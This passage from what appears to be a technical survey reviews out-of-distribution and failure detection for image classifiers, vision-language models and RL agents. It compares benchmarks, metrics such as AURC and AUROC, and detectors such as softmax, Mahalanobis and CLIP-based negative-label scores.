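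These results date from 2022, and the nine methods don't include ASH or SCALE, but the case for a new evaluation doesn't depend on the ranking. Full-spectrum detection counts every rejection of an ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R image as a mistake, whereas PyTorch-OOD counts every acceptance of an ImageNet-R image as a mistake. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, the correct decision depends on the image and the classifier, so a detector can be scored as correct for accepting one blurred dog and rejecting another.

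## Rejecting wrong answers instead of unfamiliar inputs

Zhu and colleagues want a detector to catch a classifier's ordinary mistakes as well as inputs that belong to new classes or whose appearance has changed. Many researchers in uncertainty estimation share this goal. A user needs to know when the model's answer is wrong, and an unfamiliar input is only one possible cause. Failure detection is the task of rejecting wrong answers, whatever the cause.

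Suppose a classifier receives 900 ID inputs and 100 inputs from new classes. It classifies 80% of the ID inputs correctly, but every answer to the other 100 is wrong. A perfect OOD detector rejects those 100 and accepts all 900 ID inputs. The classifier is wrong on 180 of the accepted inputs, an error rate of 20%.

The user could make the system reject more inputs, but a detector that only separates ID from OOD inputs can't identify which ID inputs to drop. Dropping them at random until 720 remain leaves 144 wrong answers, which is still 20%. A perfect failure detector also accepts 720 inputs, but the answers to all of them are right.

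### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured this gap on common test data in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and argue that a detector should reject all other inputs.

The experiments paired each of three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with nine OOD datasets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images. Each pair was tested with two networks, for a total of 54 tests. The experiments also simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the ID and OOD labels as its decisions.

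In the tests with new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. It missed more in the other tests, where it also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly. For example, a moderate increase in brightness lowered one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that flagged all the brightened images would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one.

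The 93% depends heavily on the share of OOD images in the test. If a test has equal numbers of ID and OOD images and the classifier gets 7.5% of the ID images wrong, a perfect OOD detector catches 93% of all errors. If only 1% of the images are OOD, the same detector catches 12%, because the other 88% of errors are misclassified ID images.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the results differed between the two tasks. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features, had the highest recall for classifier errors but not for OOD inputs. For each score-based detector, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A user could not find that threshold without labelled test data, so the results are better than a user could expect in deployment.

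They then removed the training images that the network misclassified and fitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box to the rest. For one network, this removed only 127 of 50,000 images. Over the 54 tests, the share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%. The gain is small but consistent, and the step takes almost no extra work. Yahiaoui and colleagues later suggested the same precaution for their own box method.

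### Risk and coverage

Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. Researchers in this field describe a system by two numbers at each threshold λ:

coverage(λ) = accepted inputs / all inputs

risk(λ) = accepted inputs with a wrong answer / accepted inputs

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. The area under it, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The table shows both for the 1,000 inputs above. It also includes a detector that recognizes every ordinary mistake but cannot tell the new classes from correctly classified inputs.

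| Detector | Risk at 72% coverage | Risk at 90% coverage | Risk at 100% coverage | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28.0% |
| Perfect on OOD inputs, random on ID inputs | 20% | 20% | 28% | 20.4% |
| Perfect on ID mistakes, blind to OOD inputs | 12% | 20% | 28% | 13.7% |
| Perfect failure detector | 0% | 20% | 28% | 4.3% |

At full coverage the detector makes no difference, because the system accepts everything. Even a perfect failure detector has an AURC above zero, since it has to accept wrong answers once coverage exceeds 72%. The lowest possible AURC therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy.

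Researchers who study misclassification usually report the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. That measure can give a method a better score for making the classifier worse, so Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommend AURC in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*.

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right, and its ten errors have the same distribution of scores as its right answers, so its AUROC is 50%. A second method changes the training so that the classifier makes ten more errors, all with very low scores. Its AUROC rises to 75%, because half of its errors are now easy to detect. But if each classifier accepts only its 80 highest-scoring images, the first has an expected error rate of 10% on those images and the second 11%.

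This happened in a milder form with ConfidNet, which trains an extra module to predict the probability of the correct class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC for errors than the softmax score averaged over Monte Carlo dropout. But dropout also improved the classifier's accuracy, and its AURC was lower than ConfidNet's on both datasets, clearly on CIFAR-100 (6.7% against 7.3%) and negligibly on CIFAR-10.

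AURC, like AUPR, depends on the share of OOD inputs. In the table, the detector that is blind to new classes beats the perfect OOD detector because ordinary mistakes outnumber OOD inputs. With 400 OOD inputs instead of 100, the blind detector's risk with 720 accepted inputs would be 36%, while the perfect OOD detector's would still be 20%. The two risks would be equal with 180 OOD inputs, the same as the number of ordinary mistakes.

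The measure also counts all wrong answers as equally harmful. With the original 100 OOD inputs and 720 inputs accepted, the perfect OOD detector lets through 144 ordinary mistakes, and the other detector lets through about 88 new-class inputs. If labelling a raccoon "dog" does twice as much harm as labelling a cat "dog", the OOD detector is the better choice.

### The softmax score on many kinds of failure

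Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare methods from misclassification detection, selective classification, OOD detection and uncertainty estimation. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers six ID datasets, including tissue slides and wildlife photographs. Besides ordinary test images, it includes corrupted images, new classes, and new varieties of known classes, such as a dog breed absent from training.

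The benchmark is meant to cover a realistic range of causes of failure. It evaluates detectors against the classifier's actual mistakes because whether an unfamiliar breed counts as OOD is subjective, but once the class labels are given, whether the classifier labels it correctly is a matter of fact.

The table shows the AURC of three scores on a transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100. For the new varieties, the transformer learned CIFAR-100's broader classes with one narrower class missing from each.

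| Test images | Softmax | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| New varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes (CIFAR-10) | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| New classes (house numbers) | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

The softmax score did best on all the images of known classes, and one of the other scores did best on each set of new classes. The pattern was similar across the benchmark. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method beat a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. They count the softmax score averaged over dropout as one such baseline.

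They also write that OOD methods lose their advantage when the new classes resemble the known ones, except in one test on house numbers. Their results are slightly more favorable to these methods, since the Mahalanobis score also beat the other two on the CIFAR-10 images above. For the wildlife photographs, though, it did much worse than the softmax score even on ordinary test images, at 18.8% against 8.6%.

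For the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the ID images that the classifier got wrong. Otherwise, a detector could gain or lose points for how it scored the classifier's ordinary mistakes. This makes each result easier to interpret, but the tests do not measure the situation in the example with 1,000 inputs, where a single threshold has to handle both new classes and ordinary mistakes.

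They also found a numerical fault that makes the softmax score look worse than it is. If one logit exceeds all the others by 20, the largest probability is only a few billionths below one. Computers usually store such numbers with 32 bits, which is too coarse to show the difference, so the probability is rounded to exactly one. The same happens with a gap of 30, so the detector can't rank an image with a gap of 20 against one with a gap of 30.

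On CIFAR-10, this affected 82% of the transformer's outputs. Switching to 64 bits raised the softmax score's AUROC for errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. The effect was very small for the convolutional networks, which were less confident. Earlier comparisons may therefore have underestimated how well the softmax score works on transformers if they used the default precision.

Averly and Chao (2023) reached similar conclusions on ImageNet in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. Like Zhu and colleagues, they want a detector to reject any image the classifier gets wrong, whatever the cause.

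The first experiment tested what happens when a detector treats every changed image as OOD. The table compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with one from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text. The detector uses the softmax score, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

| Test images | ResNet-50: correct / accepted | CLIP ResNet-50: correct / accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 72.4% / 93.9% | 59.5% / 95.4% |
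| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% / 65.7% | 35.5% / 78.4% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 36.2% / 71.6% | 60.6% / 92.3% |
| ImageNet-A (chosen because classifiers fail) | 0.0% / 81.5% | 22.8% / 89.5% |

CLIP classified far more of the renditions correctly, but a benchmark that counts accepted renditions as errors would rate it worse. Accepting every changed image would also be risky. On ImageNet-A, the ordinary network misclassified every image, yet the detector accepted more than 80% of them.

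Averly and Chao then compared five scores on several networks. The softmax score was best at catching mistakes on ID images on every network, and generally best at separating right from wrong answers on changed images. No score was consistently best on new classes. Earlier work on selective classification with OOD data had also found the softmax score best at catching mistakes on ID images. That work considered these mistakes together with new classes but left out changed images.

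The softmax score can compare well with other methods and still accept many wrong answers. The ordinary network classified 36.2% of the renditions correctly, and the detector accepted 71.6% of all renditions. Even if the detector accepted every correct answer, about half of the accepted answers would be wrong.

The softmax score seems weak on new classes partly because of where researchers put the threshold, as Zhu and colleagues had found in their comparison with GradNorm. When Averly and Chao set the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images instead of 95% of all ID images, all five scores accepted fewer images of new classes. The softmax score improved the most, reaching about the same level as the newer methods.

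Averly and Chao also report that right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart for networks with higher accuracy on changed images. This is hard to judge from their measure, the F1 score for finding correctly classified images, because it rises with accuracy even when the detector accepts everything. Such a detector scores 2a / (1 + a), where a is the accuracy, which gives 53% for the ordinary network on the renditions and 75% for CLIP.

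On ID images, where they used a measure without this problem, more accurate networks did usually make mistakes easier to detect. A ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe was an exception. It was more accurate but worse at detecting both mistakes and new classes. This agrees with Krumpl and colleagues' finding that newer training techniques can weaken detectors.

### Uncertainty from noise and from ignorance

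Uncertainty researchers also tested their methods in ways that didn't match the methods' purpose. According to Jaeger and colleagues, they almost always used ordinary test images. One exception was a 2019 study by Ovadia and others, which evaluated uncertainty estimates on corrupted images.

Studies of model uncertainty typically use measures such as the negative log-likelihood, −log p(correct class), averaged over the test images. This measure depends on both ranking and calibration, so a method can improve its result through better calibration alone, without getting better at picking out errors. It also can't be computed for images from new classes, because the classifier assigns no probability to a class it doesn't have.

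In principle, uncertainty methods can separate two sources of uncertainty. With several networks, or several runs of one network with dropout, the entropy of the average prediction has two parts. The average entropy of the individual predictions should measure noise in the data, and the disagreement between them should measure uncertainty due to limited training data. A user could take a clearer photograph if the noise is high, or collect more training data if the disagreement is high.

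If the two parts work as intended, disagreement should be better at detecting new classes, and average entropy should be better at detecting mistakes on ordinary images. Jaeger and colleagues tested this with 50 dropout runs per image. Average entropy was generally better on ordinary images, but disagreement had no general advantage on shifted ones. For new classes of wildlife, average entropy did better, with an AURC of 17.5% against 21.8% for disagreement.

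Dropout is only one way to get several predictions, and a rough one. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested a much wider range of methods on ImageNet, including some that need only one prediction. None of them produced a pair of estimates that each tracked only its own source of uncertainty. Results were close to a ceiling on general tasks, such as predicting whether an answer is correct, but tasks for a specific kind of uncertainty remained harder. A developer can therefore use these methods to decide whether to trust an answer, but has little basis for using them to determine why it is doubtful.

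### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

The studies above criticize the tests, whereas *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* criticizes the detectors. It argues that training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. Feature-based scores measure whether an input is far from the training features, and logit-based scores measure whether the model is uncertain which known class to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

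In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles using only features that cats share with dogs, so it mapped dogs to almost the same region of feature space as cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

To see how much of the problem lies in the features, the researchers trained a linear classifier on features from both ImageNet and an OOD dataset. This oracle had information that no real detector would have, but it still made errors on ImageNet-OOD. Its error was over 5% even when the features came from a very large transformer pretrained on internet images.

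They found that the Mahalanobis score also makes errors because it uses all the features. Keeping only the feature directions that worked best for a given OOD dataset raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist, so a developer who doesn't know the OOD inputs can't choose the directions in advance.

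Logit scores fail in a different way. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the model rightly has low confidence in any one of them. Logit scores separated these ID images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. They also did no better than chance on the "striped" class in Textures, because the model was as confident about those OOD images as about ID ones.

In another experiment, the researchers estimated the uncertainty in the last layer of a network that distinguished airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, this uncertainty shrank and OOD detection got worse, approaching the results of a single network. They argue that with unlimited ID data, the model would be certain of its parameters, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

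Adding a class for "anything else" works only if its training examples represent the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive. One network was trained with keyboards and porcupines as known classes and cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

The paper also rejects detecting OOD inputs with a model of the ID data's probability density p(x), even though such a model directly measures how typical an input is. In its simple example, the ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the OOD data follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detector models the ID data as a normal distribution with mean μ. The correct value, μ = 0, gives an AUROC of about 86%, because the detector also treats very negative inputs as unfamiliar, and those are almost always ID. As μ moves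 towards minus infinity, the AUROC rises to 92%, even though the model becomes an absurd description of the ID data.

The reason is that the probability of being OOD depends on a ratio:

p(OOD | x) / p(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [p(OOD) / p(ID)]

A density model supplies only p(x | ID). The rest depends on the unfamiliar inputs.

The distinction between uncertainty, distance and novelty is correct, and the dog experiment shows that the three can diverge completely. But the evidence from the oracle is weaker than it looks, because the oracle is a linear classifier on features from the end of the network, and its errors do not set a limit for every possible detector. Yahiaoui and colleagues improved far-OOD detection by adding features from earlier layers, although this didn't help with new classes that resemble known ones.

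The "striped" images are also a poor test, because Bitterwolf and colleagues had found ImageNet objects, such as zebras, among them, and a model that confidently recognizes a zebra has not made a mistake. One of the paper's language experiments may have a similar problem. It treats SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, as OOD for a classifier trained on another collection with the same three labels. The detectors accepted more than 95% of the SNLI examples, but the classifier may have labelled many of them correctly.

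The paper recommends methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By the ratio above, that requires an assumption about the OOD inputs, which the developer lacks. So the question the paper calls the right one also has no general answer, and every detector has to rely on a substitute. Whether a substitute is good enough has to be tested, and the results suggest that it often is on far-OOD data but often isn't on ImageNet-OOD.

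Some of these faults are strengths in failure detection. A photograph that shows both a dog and a cat is ID, but the classifier's single answer may well be wrong, and a user might welcome a warning. Detecting wrong answers is close to the task of deciding which known class an input belongs to, which helps explain why the softmax score does so well in Jaeger and colleagues' tests. But when a classifier confidently mistakes a dog for a cat, both kinds of detector miss the error.

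### Reasons to keep testing for novelty

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradual shift in research from detecting unseen classes towards failure detection. The shift is far from complete, since recent papers on new detectors, such as BBAS and FOLD, still report how well these detectors separate ID from OOD images. There are also good reasons to keep that test.

Labels for unfamiliar inputs have the practical advantage that they don't depend on the classifier. A raccoon is outside the classes dog, cat and car whichever classifier is tested, so researchers can label a test set once, inspect it carefully and use it for years. Failure labels mark the inputs a classifier gets wrong, so they change with every new network. Two detectors on different networks are therefore tested on different sets of errors, and a difference in their results can come from the classifier, the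 detector or both. AURC gives a fair overall score for a classifier and detector together, but it doesn't show which of them improved the result.

This advantage holds only for new classes. For images with a changed appearance, labels that don't depend on the model led benchmark designers to adopt opposite rules for the same painted dog.

Failure detection also requires its users to choose OOD data. A developer can measure ordinary mistakes on labelled ID images, but has to guess which new classes will appear and how often. That guess can determine which detector ranks higher, as the example with 180 break-even inputs showed.

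Finally, some users want to know when a class is new, even if a wrong answer does no harm. A wildlife camera that labels an unknown species as a similar known one may cause no damage, but finding unknown species could be the reason for installing it. Yang and colleagues' definition of OOD detection allows for such cases because what counts as a different distribution depends on the application.

A failure detector would reject the unknown species along with every blurred or ambiguous picture of a known one. With the 1,000 inputs above, a biologist would look through 280 rejected photographs to find the 100 that show something new. A perfect OOD detector would flag only those 100, but would leave 180 misidentified animals in the records. A project that needs both accurate records and new species would have to run two detectors, or run one and have a person sort the images it rejects.

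## Pretrained models and tasks beyond image classification

A benchmark that tests whether a model detects new classes assumes that the model never saw those classes in training. This is easy to check for a network trained only on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes and images are public, but impossible in practice for CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. CLIP's training data almost certainly included raccoons, and probably most of the other classes that benchmark designers have chosen as new.

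### What "unseen" means after training on the web

Lin and colleagues give several reasons why the usual way of building a test fails for such models. Web captions have no fixed list of classes to compare a new class with, and many developers keep their training data secret. A researcher could collect extremely rare objects instead, but some might still have been in the training data, and testing on them would reveal little about ordinary use.

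The problem also affects classifiers that look ordinary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested 54 ImageNet classifiers, including some pretrained on ImageNet-21K, captioned web images or Instagram pictures. SSB-hard is also drawn from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on that dataset may have already learned the labels of classes that SSB-hard treats as unfamiliar.

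OpenOOD v1.5 forbids methods from training on outliers whose classes appear in the OOD test. Pretraining on web data can also expose a model to those classes, but Zhang and colleagues make an exception for models such as CLIP. Whether this is unfair depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from the results. For example, if someone uses CLIP to sort holiday photographs, its exposure to raccoons during pretraining is a real advantage. But a good score on raccoons doesn't show how CLIP would handle a product released after its training ended.

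One solution is to define OOD by the task instead of the training data. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) call an image OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user names. A raccoon is then OOD for a system that sorts images into dogs, cats and cars, even if the model saw many raccoons in training. They consider the older definition, inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize", inadequate for CLIP. But "does not want to generalize" arguably covers the raccoon already, since the user doesn't want CLIP to label it a dog.

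This definition lets researchers keep the existing test sets, but the results no longer measure how a model handles something new to it. Lin and colleagues try to keep measuring this by counting an object as OOD if the model has probably learned it poorly, even if its class is common. This requires estimating what the model has learned.

Researchers can also test models on images that are rare on the web. *ICONIC-444* (2026) provides 3.1 million images for this purpose, including industrial pictures of almonds. Such images are less likely to overlap with the pretraining data, but some overlap is still possible. Failure detection avoids this problem because researchers can judge whether an answer is wrong without knowing what the model was trained on.

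### How a CLIP-based score works

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training brought the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. To classify a photograph, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training images from the task.

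The simplest detection score, MCM, applies a softmax to these similarities:

S(x) = max_k exp(s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s_k is the cosine similarity between the image and the text for class k, and T is a temperature. Suppose a photograph of a dog has similarities of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15 to "dog", "cat" and "car", and a photograph of a raccoon has 0.24, 0.23 and 0.15. With T = 0.01, the dog scores almost 100% and the raccoon 73%. Zhang and colleagues point out that this score is equivalent to the ordinary softmax score. It therefore shares the weakness of having to assign all the probability to the known classes.

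NegLabel, a 2024 method, adds "negative" labels, which are words for things outside the task:

S(x) = Σ_known exp(s_k / T) / [Σ_known exp(s_k / T) + Σ_negative exp(s_j / T)]

If the negative labels include "raccoon", with a similarity of 0.30, the raccoon's score falls to 0.3%. But NegLabel chooses words from a large database that are far from the known class names, so it may leave out "raccoon" as too close to "dog". If the best remaining match were "lamp", with a similarity of 0.17, the raccoon would score 99.9% and look more familiar than it did under MCM. Real lists of negative labels are long, so they would usually include a closer match than "lamp".

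Other methods differ mainly in where they get the extra labels. ZeroOE, the earliest, used the names of the actual OOD classes, which a user would not have. EOE uses a language model to suggest classes that might appear. AdaNeg updates its negative examples with test images, so its score for one image can depend on the images before it. CLIPN instead trains an additional text network to represent "no", using a dataset of captioned images.

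Few-shot methods also use a small number of ID images, usually one to 16 per class. LoCoOp, for example, learns better text inputs from these images and treats regions that don't show the class, such as the lawn behind a dog, as OOD examples.

Miyai and colleagues note that the image-text model SigLIP scores each image-text pair separately with a sigmoid function, so methods that rely on a softmax don't transfer to it directly.

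### Gains from pretraining and gains from detectors

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared three ImageNet-1K classifiers, all using a ViT-Base transformer. One had ordinary supervised training on ImageNet, another was zero-shot CLIP, and the third used DINOv2, which learns features from images without labels or captions. Because DINOv2 has no text network, they trained a linear classifier on its fixed features (a linear probe).

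The comparison used only the softmax score and the largest logit, since most other detectors didn't work with zero-shot CLIP. CLIP was much better than the supervised network on far-OOD data in both the standard and full-spectrum tests, but its near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2 was clearly better than the supervised network in every OOD test and also classified the ID images more accurately.

All three classifiers used the same scores, so DINOv2's lead must come from the network rather than the detector. The test doesn't show whether the training method or the amount of data was responsible. DINOv2's 142 million training images may also have included many of the near-OOD classes.

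*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates the two kinds of gain more directly by running the same two detectors on DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. The detectors are a Mahalanobis score that uses no class labels and ReSCOPED, which needs more computation. The table gives their average AUROC over nine tests that are not from OpenOOD.

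| Network | Mahalanobis without labels | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base size | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| DINOv3, small | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| DINOv3, base size | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| DINOv3, large | 99.4% | 99.2% |

With DINOv3, the choice of detector changed the average AUROC by less than half a point. Replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3 at the same size raised the average by 1.5 points for the Mahalanobis score and 3.3 for ReSCOPED. For the Mahalanobis score, the whole gain came from one test, where the AUROC rose from 82.9% to 99.0%. It fell from 95.2% to 92.3% on another test, and both networks scored at least 99.7% on the other seven, which leaves little room to compare detectors.

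The results are still notable because the score ignores class labels. Ignoring them had limited the performance of the anomaly detectors in the first version of OpenOOD, but good pretrained features seem to remove much of that disadvantage, at least on these tests.

With ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution dataset, *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 92.2% for KNN with DINOv2 across iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. In OpenOOD v1.5, KNN with an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 90.2% on far-OOD data. The two averages share only iNaturalist and Textures, so the two-point difference is at best a rough measure of how much DINOv2 helps. Many Places images also contain ImageNet objects, which may lower the DINOv2 average.

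CLIP-based detectors have improved too, but near-OOD data remain difficult for them. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) proposes a better way to choose negative labels and tests it on OpenOOD. With ImageNet-1K as ID data, the method had an AUROC of 96.7% and an FPR@95 of 18.2% on Textures, compared with 84.2% and 60.9% on NINCO, a near-OOD dataset.

The contrast is even greater on small images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the method separated handwritten digits perfectly but had an AUROC of 91.8% on CIFAR-100. KNN on a small ResNet-18 had already averaged 90.6% across CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The test sets differ, but pretraining on web data evidently hasn't made this old task easy.

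*COOkeD* (2025) compares five CLIP-based detectors, including MCM and NegLabel, and finds a wide gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results for all of them. On near-OOD data, the detectors did more than 10 points worse with ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes than with ImageNet-200's 200, even though the OOD images were the same. With more known classes, an unfamiliar image is more likely to match one by accident.

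*COOkeD* also uses textures and satellite images as the known classes, because these differ from most of what CLIP learned. With textures as ID data, none of the five detectors exceeded 70% on near-OOD images. NegLabel often did worse than MCM in these tests, so extra labels help little when CLIP can't reliably match the images to words. *COOkeD*'s method adds a classifier trained on the ID images to CLIP, which narrowed the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results and also improved results on textures and satellite images.

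*ICONIC-444* reports a similar result with industrial images. On a task with almonds, three CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialized ones, and CLIP also classified the almonds less accurately. The paper concludes that such models "inevitably fail" on specialized data outside their training distribution. A test of one CLIP model on one task doesn't support so strong a claim, but a factory would still have good reason to train a classifier on its own images.

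*Vision Also You Need* (2026) replaces CLIP's fixed comparison with several rounds of questions to a multimodal language model, which can process both images and text. It reports consistent gains over EOE, including in far-OOD tests with ImageNet-1K. However, its near-OOD tests use subsets of only 10 and 20 ImageNet classes, so they do not address the problem of a long class list.

### Which of the five problems remain active

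Miyai and colleagues, including the lead researcher behind the 2021 taxonomy, revised that taxonomy for models like CLIP. For each of the five problems, they counted the papers applying such models that appeared at leading conferences and in leading journals from 2021 to April 2025. The table gives totals from their list. Two papers on general anomaly detectors are counted in both of the first two rows.

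| Problem | Papers | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | 21 | Active | Pretraining doesn't change what counts as a defect |
| Semantic anomaly detection and novelty detection | 3 | Inactive | Scores near the ceiling with one normal class; poor fit with CLIP for several |
| Open-set recognition | 1 | Merged into OOD detection | Same definition, and OOD researchers now use its kind of test |
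| OOD detection | 26 | Active | CLIP allows detection with few or no ID images |
| Outlier detection | 1 | Inactive | CLIP needs little training data, so there is less to clean |

Scores on the usual one-class tests of semantic anomaly detection had reached about 99%. The multi-class version merges all the normal classes into one, so it makes no use of CLIP's ability to tell them apart by name. Miyai and colleagues expect that harder datasets could revive the field.

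Open-set recognition and OOD detection merged because OOD detection researchers found the common ImageNet tests too easy and began to split ImageNet's own classes into known and unknown, as open-set researchers do. Miyai and colleagues conclude that the boundary between the two fields has effectively disappeared.

Their count supports this for models like CLIP, but not for research in general, because it covers only image papers that use such models. It leaves out open-set methods for ordinary networks, such as *GHOST*, and all the recent work on anomalies in tabular data. "Inactive" here means that few researchers have applied CLIP to a problem, not that the problem has been solved or abandoned.

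Anomaly detection and OOD detection have stayed separate for a good reason, because anomalies are easier to describe in advance than OOD images. A factory that makes screws expects damaged screws, so a text such as "a damaged screw" describes most of its anomalies reasonably well. The images that could be OOD for a classifier of dogs, cats and cars are too varied to describe this way, and a researcher who wrote texts by hand to match a benchmark's OOD images would be fitting the texts to that benchmark.

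Text descriptions also may not be enough to detect industrial defects. For example, MVTec-AD includes metal nuts that are faulty only because they lie upside down. A detector needs a picture of a correctly placed nut to recognize this, so the WinCLIP+ method compares each image with a few normal examples.

### Models that answer questions

Large vision-language models, such as GPT-4V and LLaVA, answer questions about images in words. The question and the answer options can be unsuitable even if the image is ordinary. Miyai and colleagues therefore replace OOD detection with "unsolvable problem detection" for these models, and describe MM-UPD Bench, a benchmark for it that Miyai helped create.

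The benchmark modifies multiple-choice questions from an existing test, MMBench, by removing the correct option, replacing all the options with irrelevant ones, or pairing the question with the wrong image. In each case, a model should decline to answer. Removing the correct option is closest to ordinary OOD detection. For example, if the picture shows a raccoon and the options are dog, cat and car, the model should choose none of them.

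The main measure, dual accuracy, counts a success only if the model answers the original question correctly and declines the unsolvable version. A model that always answers and a model that always declines both score zero. If a model answers 70% of the original questions correctly and declines 70% of the unsolvable ones, its dual accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how often the two successes occur on the same question.

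LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, two open models from 2023, completely failed to withhold answers. GPT-4V did better but still fell short of the best possible score. Adding "None of the above" as an option helped some models, while others did better when told to say so if no option was correct. These results show that a model's measured ability to decline can depend on the wording of the question, though they are too old to show what current models do.

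*OODBench* changes the images instead. It covers two kinds of difficult objects from common classes. Some have little connection to the main scene, such as a backpack at the edge of a photograph of a football match. Others appear in an unusual form, with some of the features a model would use to recognize them missing or distorted.

To find such objects automatically, Lin and colleagues estimate how strongly an image x is linked to a description c:

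PMI(x, c) = log [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))]

This quantity, pointwise mutual information, is zero if the image and the description occur together no more often than by chance. Nobody can calculate it exactly for web data, but the similarity scores of models trained like CLIP should rise and fall with it. Lin and colleagues use several such models to flag the objects with weak links. Objects that all the models flag go into the hard group, and objects that only some flag go into the simple group. People then check the selection.

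The procedure produced about 77,000 yes-or-no questions, from which Lin and colleagues randomly sampled about 40,000, with 22,000 in the simple group and 18,000 in the hard one. Further questions test whether a model can count the objects and reason about them. They tested ten state-of-the-art models, and both open and closed models performed notably worse than on ordinary images.

Choosing images that CLIP-like models do badly on could bias the test against those models, as happened with ImageNet-O. Requiring several models to agree reduces this risk for the hard group, and closed models also fail, which suggests that the difficulty is general.

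*OODBench*'s larger limitation is that it doesn't test detection as OpenOOD defines it. It scores a model on whether it recognizes the backpack, not on whether it flags that it might have missed it. The backpack belongs to a known class under OpenOOD's definitions, so the benchmark measures how well models recognize known objects in unusual images.

### Agents that act over time

An agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses a series of actions, and each action affects what it observes next. *OOD-RL-Bench* therefore labels moments in a run, instead of separate images, as ID or OOD. ID data come from runs without faults in LunarLander, a simulator in which the agent must land a small spacecraft. OOD data come from runs in which a fault begins partway through. The nine types of fault include corrupted or delayed observations and changes in how the spacecraft responds to its engines.

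Only some of these faults can be tested with OOD data collected in advance, as in an image benchmark. If an engine loses power, the spacecraft ends up somewhere else and the agent reacts differently from then on, so the simulation has to run again with the fault. For faults in the observations, *OOD-RL-Bench* alters a stored run. This is simpler and allows an exact comparison with the original, but it leaves out the wrong actions an agent would take in response to corrupted readings.

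*OOD-RL-Bench* also calculates AUROC differently, by comparing the scores after a fault begins with the scores of fault-free runs at the same time steps. A detector's scores can drift during a normal run, because a spacecraft near the ground is in a different situation from one that has just started. Without this matching, a detector could seem to recognize faults only because they occur late in the run.

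Several of the eight detectors identified corrupted observations accurately, but delayed observations and changes in the response to actions were hard to detect. Delayed observations are probably hard to detect because each reading is normal but arrives at the wrong time. Measuring distance from normal data, which works well for many images, therefore can't detect the delay.

One detector instead predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and measures the error of its best prediction. Another, CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time:

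g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − v − k)

Here e_t is the quantity being monitored, v is its normal average, and k is an allowance for noise. If v is 1, k is 0.5 and a fault raises e_t to 2, the total grows by 0.5 per step. It reaches an alarm threshold of 5 after ten steps, so a brief fault may never trigger the alarm. Image benchmarks have no equivalent of this delay. The published results come from one simulator and one trained agent, so the ranking of faults by difficulty may not apply to other systems.

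### Classes added after training

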